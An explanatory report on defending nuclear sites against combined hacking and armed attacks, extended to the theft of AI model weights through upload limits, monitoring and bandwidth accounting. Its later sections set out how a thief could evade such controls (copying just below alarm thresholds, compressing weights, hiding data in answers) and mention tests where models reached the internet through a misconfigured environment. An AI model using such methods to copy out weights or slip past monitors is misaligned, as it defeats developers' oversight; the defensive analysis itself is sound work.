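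The scenarios used for testing cannot be the same set the operator used to develop the requirements. The people who set the requirements should also be independent of those who implement them and those who check the result. Otherwise, a team could design a network to stop five particular attacks and then declare it secure after testing it against only those five.

For scenarios that could lead to theft of nuclear material or an unacceptable release of radioactivity, the IAEA tells operators to assume a likelihood of 1. If this covers the success of the hack as well as the attempt, it amounts to setting Gordon and Wyss's cyber effectiveness to zero. System effectiveness is then what physical protection can achieve without the hacked systems.

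This assumption removes the need to estimate a hacker's chance of success, and it favours separate zones and backups, which still help after a hack. But it leaves out the benefit of making a network harder to enter, so an operator can't use it to choose between two ways of doing that.

### What the guides include on blended attacks

In NSS 42-G, the IAEA recommends that states include blended attacks in their threat assessments and contingency plans, and in exercises that test their ability to respond to computer incidents. It also says risk assessments should cover physical protection, insiders and computer security together, and involve experts from each field.

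Operators should also consider whether a computer incident is preparation for a later attack. Snell and Rivers represent this preparation stage with the probability of detecting the plot before the assault. Computer staff therefore need to tell the guard force about suspicious faults, even ones they have already repaired.

NSS 17-T similarly recommends that operators of individual facilities identify ways attackers could combine cyber and physical actions, and consider whether an attack on one function is part of a larger attack. One passage on testing lists blended attacks as something that scenarios "might include", while a later one recommends that operators include them. The IAEA lists force-on-force exercises as one way to test against blended attacks, but does not require them.

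The guides leave each state to define the threat and decide how much risk to accept. The state also expects to help operators against attackers more capable than those in the design basis threat. If it has separate regulators for guards and computers, the IAEA wants a body or mechanism to coordinate them. Without coordination, one regulator could approve the response plan and the other the network, with neither checking whether the plan works when the network fails.

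States also choose between a prescriptive approach, in which the regulator specifies the security measures, and a performance-based approach, in which it sets objectives and lets operators decide how to meet them. A state can combine the two.

### Critical digital assets in the United States

The United States uses a combination. Its main rule on computer security at power reactors is title 10, section 73.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), issued in 2009. It requires plants to provide "high assurance" that their digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks, up to and including the design basis threat. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions.

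Section 73.54 makes the cyber security programme part of the physical protection programme but does not mention blended attacks. The public design basis threat lists cyber attack without linking it to an armed assault. The public rules therefore do not make clear how strong a combined attack a plant must be able to defeat.

Another rule, section 73.55, addresses part of the problem by requiring two alarm stations, designed so that no single act within the design basis threat can disable both. Because that threat includes cyber attack, placing the stations far apart may not be enough if they depend on the same software.

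Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first published in 2010, describes one acceptable way to comply with section 73.54. Plants identify their critical systems, then the critical digital assets within them, meaning devices whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency functions. They place these assets behind layers of network defences and apply controls for areas such as passwords, removable media and training. The guide numbers its levels in the opposite order to the IAEA's, so level 4 is the most protected. The guide is not binding, but plants commit to a method in cyber security plans that the commission approves.

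### The burden of controls

At first, plants had to address 148 controls for each critical digital asset. For 2,500 assets, the highest number that Snell and Rivers mention for one site, that meant 370,000 pairs of assets and controls. If each took 15 minutes, the work would take 92,500 hours, or about 46 years for one person working full time. Plants could reduce the work by assessing similar devices together. They could also use an alternative control, or show that a control was unnecessary because the attack it addressed was impossible, but they had to document their reasons.

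This approach also spreads effort poorly. At the three-layer site, it would require assessing both the portal and vault sensors against all 148 controls, although the portal sensor matters far more.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry association, later developed a graded approach in its guidance NEI 13-10, which the commission's staff accepted. Assets that could directly harm an important function still get a detailed assessment. A plant can give some other assets a smaller baseline set of protections if its own staff would detect a compromise and compensate for it before it did harm.

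This is another form of timely detection, and it depends on how soon a compromise takes effect. A weekly check should reveal an altered maintenance schedule in time if the change takes a month to affect equipment. But if hackers disable an alarm link minutes before an assault, even an hourly check may be too late. An operator who considers only how quickly accidental failures take effect could therefore put a device in the wrong group.

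### The revision of US rules in 2026

The US rules are under revision. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. According to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), officials said in March 2026 that they were on target to have the revised rules ready by the 23 November deadline.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new security rules in June 2026. The NRC (2026) says in its press release that the rules would replace several prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones and offer options to accommodate digital systems. The release does not mention cyber attacks, but the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) includes a second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, so guidance on critical digital assets is part of the proposed changes.

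The commission presents the proposal as a way to reduce burdens without compromising security, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says its clear objective is to save reactor owners money. Both could be right about the cost, but whether security suffers depends on what the new performance requirements measure and how strictly the commission tests them. The public had only 30 days to comment. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), the commission was issuing changes so quickly at the time that they were difficult to track.

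### Compliance or measured performance?

An inspector can check prescribed controls without estimating how likely a hacker is to succeed, and the regulator does not have to share sensitive details of the threat. The IAEA considers this approach particularly suitable where the threat and the potential consequences are both low. However, it makes the regulator responsible for whether the measures are sufficient. A performance-based approach gives operators more flexibility but requires expertise from both the operator and the regulator. The IAEA suggests that the two approaches can be combined, for example by using performance requirements where the potential impact is high and prescribed controls where it is low.

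An accurate compliance score can still mislead. If a site with 370,000 combinations of assets and controls has 99 percent of them in order, it still has 3,700 gaps. Those gaps could be scattered among unimportant devices, or a few together could open a route to the alarm display. Compliance checks can also test the wrong thing, as at Y-12, where staff checked only that a device was sending a signal.

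Performance is difficult to measure too. The IAEA noted in 2021 that there was no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risk. But a site can measure what happens after a hack succeeds. During an exercise, staff can take a sensor or radio link out of service, with precautions to keep the site protected, and time how long operators take to notice, switch to a backup and send guards.

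Suppose a regulator required a probability of interruption of at least 0.50 after the loss of any one zone. The three-layer site with each sensor in its own zone would fail even if it had every prescribed control, because its probability would be only 0.30. Adding the guard at the portal would raise the probability to 0.55, enough to pass.

The controls would still be needed alongside such a test. The test assumes that the hacker gets into only one zone, and the controls at the boundaries make this assumption reasonable. It also leaves out hackers who steal the guards' schedules or the list of broken cameras without disabling anything. This information could help an armed team choose when and where to attack.

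## What have simulations and exercises of blended attacks found?

A site can estimate how much a successful hack would weaken its defenses by simulating an attack hundreds of times or by having specialists play one out on a map. Sandia has done both for hypothetical reactor sites, and the results seem to conflict. In its simulation, published in July 2025, guards lost about five in six attacks once hackers had disabled every sensor system. In its tabletop exercise, published that September, guards won every time.

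### Sixteen combinations of hacked sensors

Maccarone and colleagues used the combat simulation Dante to model an attack on a small modular reactor. Six attackers try to break through the fences and a series of doors to reach the reactor. Twelve armed guards defend the site from towers, a patrol car and posts inside the building. For simplicity, the attackers win as soon as they breach the reactor's containment hatch.

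The site has four sensor systems that a hacker could disable:

- fence sensors, counted together with the cameras on the guard towers
- cameras on the outside of the building and in the containment room
- door sensors
- motion detectors in the bays where the building receives deliveries.

Each of the four systems could be either working or hacked, which gives 16 combinations. Maccarone and colleagues simulated 600 attacks for each combination. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the guards won.

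| | Door sensors and motion detectors working | Motion detectors hacked | Door sensors hacked | Both hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and fence sensors working | 97.8 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Cameras hacked | 97.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Fence sensors hacked | 97.2 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Cameras and fence sensors hacked | 65.2 | 64.8 | 16.8 | 16.2 |

The guards won 97.8 percent of attacks when all four systems worked and 16.2 percent when all four were hacked. They still won nearly every time when only the cameras or only the fence sensors worked. They won 64.8 percent when only the door sensors worked and 16.8 percent when only the motion detectors did. The motion detectors alone were therefore no better than no sensors at all, since a difference of 0.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

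The study's text uses the number 13 for two cases, one with only the fence sensors working and one with only the motion detectors working. The published regression coefficients show that case 13 is the one with the motion detectors, and the table above follows the coefficients.

The guards' orders probably explain most of the pattern. In the simulation, a few guards go to investigate if an alarm only detects movement, but guards take up prepared defensive positions inside the building if it also confirms a threat. The motion detectors cannot confirm a threat. The building and tower cameras can confirm one early, while the door sensors can do so only when the attackers are already at the building.

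### Why losing both cameras and fence sensors is so damaging

Maccarone and colleagues analysed the results with logistic regression, which estimates how much each hacked system multiplies the odds of a win. It also estimates an interaction for each combination, meaning any effect beyond what the separate hacks would predict.

With everything working, the guards win about 45 attacks for each one they lose. Hacking the cameras multiplies those odds by 0.926, and hacking the fence sensors multiplies them by 0.759. If that were all, the guards would still win about 32 attacks for each loss, or 97 percent. But the interaction multiplies the odds by a further 0.0588:

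odds of a win = 45.2 × 0.926 × 0.759 × 0.0588 = 1.9

That is 1.9 wins for each loss, or about 65 percent.

One would expect an interaction like this when two systems back each other up. Two independent sensors that each detect 95 percent of intruders detect 99.75 percent together. Detection drops only to 95 percent if one sensor is lost, but to zero if both are.

Maccarone and colleagues therefore require the cameras and the fence sensors to be in separate security zones. If all four systems share one network, a single intrusion can reduce the guards' win rate to 16.2 percent. If only the cameras and fence sensors share a zone, it can reduce the rate to 65.2 percent. Under the proposed design, which puts the door sensors and motion detectors together in a third zone, the guards still win at least 97.2 percent of the time after losing any one zone.

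According to the bounding formula, attackers would do better to hack the single network than to attack without hacking, unless the network kept out more than about 97 percent of hackers.

The case for separate zones is stronger than the case for the security levels. Maccarone and colleagues gave the cameras and fence sensors stricter protection than the other two systems because hacking either one alone lowered the defenders' odds of winning. But those drops, from 97.8 percent to 97.7 and 97.2, are small enough to be random variation. The bottom row of the table better justifies strict protection for the cameras and fence sensors. It also justifies protecting the door sensors more strongly than the design does. Once a hacker controls the cameras and fence sensors, the defenders win 65 percent of attacks if the door sensors still work, but 17 percent if those are hacked too.

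A boundary between zones helps only if hackers cannot cross it. *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture (DCSA)* (Maccarone, 2026) describes a way to check this for a microreactor's control systems. Analysts draw the zones and their connections as a mathematical network, state where the hacker starts, and have a computer test every sequence of moves for one that ends with the hacker in a forbidden combination of zones. At the Dante site, the forbidden combination would be the cameras and the fence sensors. The check covers only the connections in the drawing, so it would miss an unlisted technician's laptop that links two zones.

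### Guards who won more often without door sensors

In the simulation, hacking only the door sensors raised the guards' win rate from 97.8 to 99.5 percent. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the guards won more often without the door sensors in all six comparisons in which the cameras or fence sensors still worked.

Maccarone and colleagues suggest that the guards' orders are to blame. Door alarms had a high priority, so the simulated guards rushed to contain the threat and exposed themselves to fire. They recommend reviewing the guards' tactics and then repeating the analysis. Removing the door sensors instead would gain a percentage point or two when the other alarms were working, but would leave the site without a useful alarm if hackers had disabled the others.

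### What the simulation assumes

The simulated guards in Dante do not know that they are under cyber attack, and they treat silent sensors as a sign that nothing is happening. Maccarone and colleagues assumed this because they had too little evidence about how real guards would behave. *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise* (Erdman, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) describes a live exercise that Sandia hosted in May 2023, in which guards grew suspicious about 75 minutes before the cyber specialists did and stopped the intrusion. Erdman, Rowland and colleagues call the results anecdotal because they tried only one scenario. Guards that alert would probably do better than Dante's, but they may also wait before responding if they suspect that an alarm is a distraction.

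Communications in the simulation never fail. The alarm station takes ten seconds to process the first report, the commander takes five seconds to decide, and guards confirm their orders within another ten. A hacker who also disrupted the radios could worsen the results in every row of the table.

The attackers follow the same plan in all 16 cases. Real attackers who knew which sensors were out of service could choose their route accordingly, as path analysts assume they will. The high scores in the upper rows may therefore be too optimistic.

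The study also covers only detection. *Cyber Integration, Remote and Autonomous Operations* (Moosir, 2024), an earlier Sandia analysis of a hypothetical microreactor, found that losing fence sensors and biometric door readers had little effect and losing cameras had a moderate one. The effect was severe for hydraulic vehicle barriers and remotely operated weapons, which provide delay and response. The analysis gives only these three grades, without probabilities, so its results are hard to compare with Dante's percentages. Still, a site that replaces guards with remotely operated weapons also puts part of its response on a network, and the Dante results do not cover that risk.

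A US defence agency has checked Dante's modelling of combat between two forces, but Sandia added the cyber effects for this work. The regression does not validate the simulation, because it has 16 terms for 16 cases and would reproduce the win rates exactly even if the simulated guards behaved nothing like real ones. Maccarone and colleagues warn against using their results as design advice for real sites, because the building, sensors and response plan would change the outcome.

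### Four attacks on a tabletop

Evans and colleagues brought together specialists from Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory to attack and defend a hypothetical site with three small reactors. The attackers, defenders and referees each had one cyber specialist and one physical protection specialist. The two sides planned for about an hour in separate rooms. They then took turns, with neither side present for the other's moves.

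The defenders won all four scenarios, but their losses varied. In the third, they lost one guard and one tower. In the fourth, the attackers had capabilities beyond the assumed design basis threat, and the defenders lost six armed staff and two towers before a guard stopped the last attacker inside a reactor building.

In the first three scenarios, the hack delayed detection but did not prevent it. Guards would normally have detected the attackers at the outer fence, but with the electronic systems disabled or showing false information, the attackers got much closer before anyone noticed. In one scenario, the exercise gave the tower guards only a 5 percent chance of seeing them approach in the dark. But the towers overlooked the entrances to the reactor buildings, so the attackers had to attack the guards before they could get in, which revealed their presence.

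Evans and colleagues repeated the third scenario with staff monitoring the protection network for intrusions. They noticed unusual activity and warned the security supervisors, and the hackers failed to disable the sensors. The guards stopped the attackers just after they breached the outer fence and lost nobody. This suggests that detecting a hack early can restore the guards' early warning of an assault, but it is one replay of one scenario, and the attackers kept to their original plan after losing the benefit of the hack. According to Evans and colleagues, few if any plants monitor their protection networks in this way.

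The hypothetical site's network was also almost undivided, and its administrators shared passwords, so one compromised password could give a hacker control of the whole protection system.

### How much do four wins prove?

Evans and colleagues simulated each exchange of fire 100 times. If a person was put out of action in at least 60 of the simulations, the exercise counted them as out of action. This rule speeds up a tabletop exercise, but it can make a defence look more reliable than it is. If the guards have to win four fights in a row and have a 60 percent chance in each, they would win all four only 13 percent of the time, yet the exercise would record a win. The rule can also work against the guards, since it treats a 59 percent chance of stopping an attacker as a failure.

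There were also only four scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, a 95 percent confidence interval for the guards' true win rate would run from about 40 to 100 percent. Evans and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the site is secure. They acknowledge that some of the attacks could have succeeded against a tired or understaffed guard force, and that attackers with more time to plan might have broken into a reactor building in the third scenario.

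A later series of tabletop exercises had more mixed results. In slides from April 2026, Hahn describes exercises at three hypothetical sites, each facing five attackers, a hacker and an insider. The teams tested the loss of the cameras, the badge-controlled locks and the perimeter sensors, separately and together.

| Site | Armed guards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled reactor with conventional security | 7 | Guards win in every case |
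| Microreactor | 3 | Attackers can win even without a hack, depending on the guards' rules of engagement |
| Small modular reactor | 12 | Guards win after any single loss, but lose after two of the three double losses and after the triple loss |

The site with the most guards was not the most resilient. At the water-cooled reactor, the attackers needed about 83 minutes to complete their tasks and lost even when the teams assumed that they had entered the building undetected. At the small modular reactor, Hahn found that the towers gave little advantage without the perimeter sensors. In Dante, too, the guards coped with any single loss, and only one of the six double losses hurt them badly.

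### Layers that work without a network

In the tabletop exercises, most of the defences that saved the sites were ones a hacker could not switch off. At the three-reactor site, these were guards with a clear view of the entrances, lighting with no network control, and steel grating cages around the doors. The cages had electronic locks, but attackers still had to break through the grating if the locks failed in the locked position. Evans and colleagues recommend backing up magnetic locks with physical ones, and giving every site enough detection, delay and response to stop an attack without relying on electronics.

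At the microreactor in the 2026 series, adding cages to the doors turned the attackers' win into a loss. Unlike a new firewall, a cage helps whether or not the attackers have a hacker, and its value does not depend on an estimate of the hacker's skill. Cages also slow down staff and emergency crews, so designers have to check them against the site's safety requirements.

Detection by guards is less dependable than steel barriers. Guards cannot see well in fog or darkness, and those at Y-12 heard hammering but mistook it for maintenance work. Guards are also a useful backup only if someone acts on their reports.

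### Would a real site collapse or hold?

That last condition may account for much of the difference between the simulation and the 2025 tabletop. In Dante, when a guard sees an intruder or hears gunfire, the commander can send others to investigate, but the guards take up their defensive positions only in response to a camera or door sensor. If hackers have disabled all of these, the simulated guards never take those positions, even when they report gunfire. In the tabletop, everyone treated gunfire as proof of an attack, and the response leader moved people to meet it.

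The tabletop players had other advantages. They knew an attack was coming because they had spent an hour planning for one. In the first three scenarios, the hackers also left some sensors working, whereas no sensors work in Dante's worst case. The two sites also have different layouts, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Path analysis offers a way to reconcile the results. After a hack, the outcome depends largely on whether the first detection that does not rely on the network comes before the critical detection point. Suppose hackers disable every sensor at the three-layer site, where the response takes 15 minutes, but a guard is certain to notice the attackers when they start on one of the barriers. The probability of interruption is 0.96 if that barrier is the portal, but only 0.13 if it is the vault. These figures are new calculations from the inputs that Gordon and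 Wyss published.

A fairly easy test would be to change one rule in Dante, so that the guards go to their defensive positions when gunfire is reported, and then simulate the worst case another 600 times. If the guards' win rate rose from 16 percent to about 90 percent, their orders would be the main cause of the collapse, and a real site with similar orders could fix the problem by rewriting them. If the win rate stayed low, the cause would be late warning, and the site would need earlier detection or longer delays.

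Researchers could also test the same site with both methods. Simulating each of the tabletop's scenarios 600 times would show how likely its four wins were. Playing Dante's worst case as a tabletop exercise would show whether people find responses that the simulated guards cannot. According to Hahn, Sandia planned further changes to Dante for June 2026, but neither comparison appears in the slides.

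Neither method can show how long real staff take to respond. Erdman and colleagues point out that tabletop exercises leave out the technology, so they cannot properly test how quickly and reliably people perform. An operator could measure this by sending a mock intruder into the site during an unannounced drill, with a group of sensors out of service, and recording where someone first notices the intruder and how long the guards then take to reach their positions. If the intruder would need longer than that to get through the remaining barriers, the site could probably cope without those sensors.

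## How long would it take to steal model weights, and could anyone stop it in time?

Analysts can also compare delay with response time at an AI data center, where the target is a file of model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. According to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, weights can be exfiltrated (copied out of a facility or network without authorization) physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the data center's internet connection.

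The examples below assume a file of two terabytes, enough for one trillion numbers at two bytes each. This is not the published size of any particular model.

### Copying over the network

On a network, the barrier is the speed of the connection:

delay = file size in bits / outbound rate in bits per second

Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second needs 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

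To stop the copying, someone has to notice the traffic, decide that it is a theft and cut the connection, all of which can be done without travelling. Suppose this takes an hour on average, with the usual standard deviation of 30 percent, and the alarm comes as the copying starts. The third column of the table shows the results of EASI's formula under these assumptions. The last column applies the critical detection point, using a response time of exactly one hour. All the figures are new calculations.

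| Outbound limit | Time to copy two terabytes | Chance of stopping the copy after an alarm at the start | Data still to copy at the critical detection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.03 | No such point |
| 4.4 gigabits a second | 1 hour | 0.50 | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | more than 0.99 | 450 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | more than 0.99 | 45 gigabytes |
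| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | more than 0.99 | 4.5 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | more than 0.99 | 0.45 gigabytes |

An automatic cut-off helps most on the fastest connection. If it acts ten seconds after the alarm, a thief copying at 10 gigabits a second gets only 12.5 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the file. But a large backup or a busy hour can look like a theft. If the cut-off wrongly stopped a service for half an hour every week, customers would lose 26 hours of service a year, and managers would be tempted to raise its threshold or exempt some systems.

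A hacker also has to break in before copying anything. Suppose staff have a 0.3 chance of recognizing the break-in, a 0.3 chance of noticing the hacker move towards the weights, and a 0.9 chance of getting an alarm when the copying starts. If the first two alarms come days before the copying, the probability of interruption is 0.52 at 10 gigabits a second and 0.95 at 1 gigabit a second. The automatic cut-off would raise the probability at the faster speed to about 0.95 as well. But a 0.9 chance of detection is plausible only if the copying is fast enough to stand out.

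### A speed limit as a barrier

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) argues for limiting how much data can leave a data center. Thieves usually want small files, such as emails or source code, but model weights are so large that a limit could stop their theft while still letting the data center send responses to customers. Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that such limits could fairly cheaply leave physical theft as the only way to get the weights out, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful defence even without such a strong guarantee.

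The AI developer Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic, so they provide both delay and detection. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make stealing the weights before being detected very difficult, but the announcement gives no rate. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the controls as a step towards networks with no outside connection. It places state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the Level 3 protections.

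*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a stricter version. Security Level 5 is the highest protection level that RAND, a US research institute, has defined for AI systems, and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Each organization sets its own limit.

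Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. Delay normally helps only after detection, but weights can lose value while the thief is still copying them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish thefts too fast for people to stop, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may be worthless by the time the copy is complete. If a model were worthless after a year, a limit of about 0.5 megabits a second would protect a two-terabyte file without any detection. Delay alone would not protect highly enriched uranium in this way, because it remains usable for far longer than any theft would take.

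How much this protects depends on what the thief wants. A competitor may have no use for a year-old model. But Anthropic's 2025 protections were meant for models that might help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model with that ability keeps it when a better one comes out.

The limit also has to be a hard one, because if a 10-gigabit connection has only an alarm for unusual traffic, a thief can ignore the alarm and finish before staff respond. With a hard limit of 1 gigabit a second, the thief could copy slowly to avoid detection until 450 gigabytes remained and then use the full rate, like an intruder who sneaks as far as the critical detection point and then hurries. At 10 megabits a second, the thief could rush only the last 4.5 gigabytes.

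The limit has to apply to all outbound traffic combined, because a thief may control many computers. *SNAS* (2026) describes how Snowflake, a cloud data company, limits outbound traffic from each computing node on its platform to protect its infrastructure from customers' programs. If an AI data center had only a limit of 1 megabit a second on each computer, a thief who controlled 10,000 of them could send 10 gigabits a second, and the 185-day delay would shrink to 27 minutes.

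A forgotten connection would also bypass the limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluation environment. An analyst who had treated that environment's boundary as closed would have calculated the wrong delay, though these incidents were not weight thefts.

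### Will anyone notice a slow copy?

At transfer speeds below about 1 gigabit a second, staff have enough time to respond, so the outcome depends on whether they notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance of detection each day. The total chance of catching the thief therefore grows with each day of copying, as it grows with each removal when an insider steals uranium in small amounts. The table gives the chance of detecting the theft at least an hour before the copy is complete.

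| Outbound limit | 1% daily chance | 5% daily chance | 5% daily chance, file one sixteenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 100 megabits a second | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 10 megabits a second | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 1 megabit a second | 0.84 | more than 0.99 | 0.45 |

If the daily chance of detecting the theft is 1 percent, cutting the transfer limit from 10 megabits a second to 1 raises the overall chance of detection from 17 percent to 84 percent. Keeping the limit at 10 megabits a second and raising the daily chance to 5 percent increases the overall chance to 61 percent.

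The table uses the same daily chance of detection at every speed, although faster copying should be easier to notice. If that chance rose in proportion to speed, the total risk would be roughly the same at any speed, because faster copying takes fewer days. With a fixed alarm threshold, the risk jumps when copying reaches the threshold, so a patient thief would stay just below it. The threshold would then determine how long the theft takes, even if the hard limit on copying speed is much higher.

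### How low can the limit go?

A data center that serves the public has to send out its answers, and Rinberg and colleagues (2025) say that such centers often handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a day. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day needs an average of 93 megabits a second. A thief who used all of that capacity could steal a two-terabyte file in two days, but customers would get no answers and would complain. A thief who used a tenth of it would need 20 days.

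Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and call for other controls when they aren't. The assumption fits their main case, a developer that uses its best models mostly for its own research. They suggest doing as much processing as possible inside the enclave, for example by combining results or removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer.

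A public service has to send out the text its model produces over its lifetime. Greenblatt argued that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as it has parameters, because a developer expecting far more use would benefit from training a better model. He was very unsure of this ratio and thought the total output could be a few orders of magnitude larger than the model. A model with a trillion parameters that generated ten trillion tokens would send out about 21 terabytes at 17 bits a token, about ten times the size of the assumed file. If the data center could compress its output to 0.1 bits a token, which Greenblatt considered optimistic, the total would be 0.125 terabytes.

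This kind of compression runs a weaker model, one whose theft the developer could accept, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each word of the answer, and the data center sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced text to about 3 percent of its size by having a model shorten its answer before compressing it. At that ratio, the 1,000 gigabytes a day would become 30, and a thief using the whole connection would need 67 days instead of two. The customer receives the shortened answer, but the shortening did not lower answer quality in tests on mathematics and coding.

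Rinberg and colleagues (2026) also tried sending only ten yes-or-no answers from a strong model to a weaker one. The weaker model then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first, depending on the benchmark. But when the weaker model answered its own questions in a control test, it came within ten percentage points of that result on every benchmark and did slightly better on two. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the weaker model reason for longer, so ten yes-or-no answers are far from a substitute for a full answer.

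Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them out. Brown and colleagues found that a small open model lost little accuracy when shrunk to about one sixteenth of its size and then retrained briefly, and they suggest that larger models may shrink further. If the same compression worked on the assumed file, the 185-day delay at 1 megabit a second would fall to less than 12 days. Operators who set a limit should therefore calculate the delay for the smallest copy that would still be useful, but nobody has published that figure for a leading model. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, but a thief who could do without a fifth of the file would need a fifth less time.

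These measures do little to protect small secrets. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. At 1 megabit a second, stealing 100 megabytes of code would take about 13 minutes.

### Carrying out a drive

Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. Someone who walks it to a car in ten minutes moves data at about 27 gigabits a second, faster than any connection in the first table. Once the network is slow enough, carrying out a drive becomes the weakest path.

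Ordinary path analysis suits this kind of theft well. The thief has to reach a machine that holds the weights, copy them and walk out past the guards. If the drive takes data at one gigabyte a second, copying takes 33 minutes and reaching the car takes another 10, so an alarm when the thief plugs in the drive would give guards 43 minutes to respond. If an employee copies the file without raising an alarm, only the exit search can still catch them. They go through it only once, so random searches are as weak here as against abrupt theft.

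Greenblatt therefore proposed a data center with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch one another. He acknowledged that a metal detector could miss a storage device that isn't made of metal. Encryption can help when searches fail, because a thief who takes an encrypted drive also needs the key. RAND includes hardware-based encryption of stored weights among its controls.

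Network limits make drives more common, because the SL5 draft requires any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. A thief might hide an extra drive among the legitimate ones, but staff can number and count the drives, much as a nuclear site counts sealed containers.

Network and physical protection do not always improve together. In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic reported building prototypes of isolated computing environments to learn how much they would slow its work. It had not concentrated on physical security to match, but the same update added data center physical security as a goal.

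### Where the likeness to stolen uranium ends

Copying at 1 megabit a second is much like protracted theft. The thief takes about 11 gigabytes a day. Each day's copying is hard to notice, but the operator's chance of catching the theft grows the longer it continues.

But when an insider takes uranium, an accurate enough inventory will show the loss. RAND also lists regular checks of the weights' integrity, which can reveal that someone has altered them. These checks would not detect a theft by copying, because copying leaves the original file unchanged.

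Guards can stop a thief who is leaving with uranium, and police can recover it later. Weights sent over a network can't be recovered this way, because the thief can copy them immediately. Defenders therefore have to stop a network theft before it is complete, as they do with sabotage. If the weights are on a stolen drive, guards have until the thief connects it to another computer.

If staff cut the connection after a thief has copied 80 percent of the file, the thief needs only the remaining 20 percent on the next attempt. Greenblatt suggests that the operator regularly rearrange the model's weights, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together easily. There is no equivalent countermeasure for uranium. If the operator did this every day and the limit were 10 megabits a second, the thief would get only about 5 percent of any one arrangement.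 A capable thief might still work out how the pieces correspond.

### Accounting for outbound data

Copying the weights doesn't shrink the file, so an operator has to look for signs of theft in the network traffic. The equivalent of nuclear "material unaccounted for" would be outbound data that no legitimate activity explains. Thiergart and colleagues include bandwidth accounting among the controls that should accompany the hard limit.

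Counting outgoing data is easier than weighing plutonium, because equipment can record every bit that passes, but it is uncertain how much traffic to expect. Suppose a service sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day, its staff can predict the daily total with a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes, and they investigate whenever the total is more than 20 gigabytes above the prediction. They would have a false alarm on about 2 percent of days. A thief who took 5 gigabytes a day would raise the share of days with an alarm only to about 7 percent, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of theft.

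A running total would make the theft easier to detect. After 100 days, the excess would be 500 gigabytes. If the daily errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 100 gigabytes, so the theft would stand out clearly when only a quarter of the file was gone. This method works only if the forecast doesn't adapt to the theft. Staff who based each month's forecast on the previous month's traffic would soon count the extra 5 gigabytes as normal, just as the Luch institute treated small losses of uranium as normal.

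Counting cannot reveal a thief who hides stolen data inside ordinary answers, because the total stays the same. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose checking the answers instead. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the system fixes the seed, a separate trusted server can run the model again on the same question and check whether the model would have given that answer. Even when no data is hidden, the two runs do not always match because of small differences between computers, so a thief could still hide a little data.

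On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut that room to less than 0.5 percent of the information sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They write "1000Gb", but the calculation works only for gigabytes.) Their abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, but their list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If these rates applied to each answer, a service with a million answers a day could have up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Operators could investigate every alarm only at the lower rate. The check covers only the model's answers, so a thief could still send the weights out through other traffic.

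Anthropic has begun to try this approach. Its October 2026 update describes a prototype that checks whether answers to real users come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. That is some evidence that the signatures can detect accidental errors, but a thief would be trying to evade detection.

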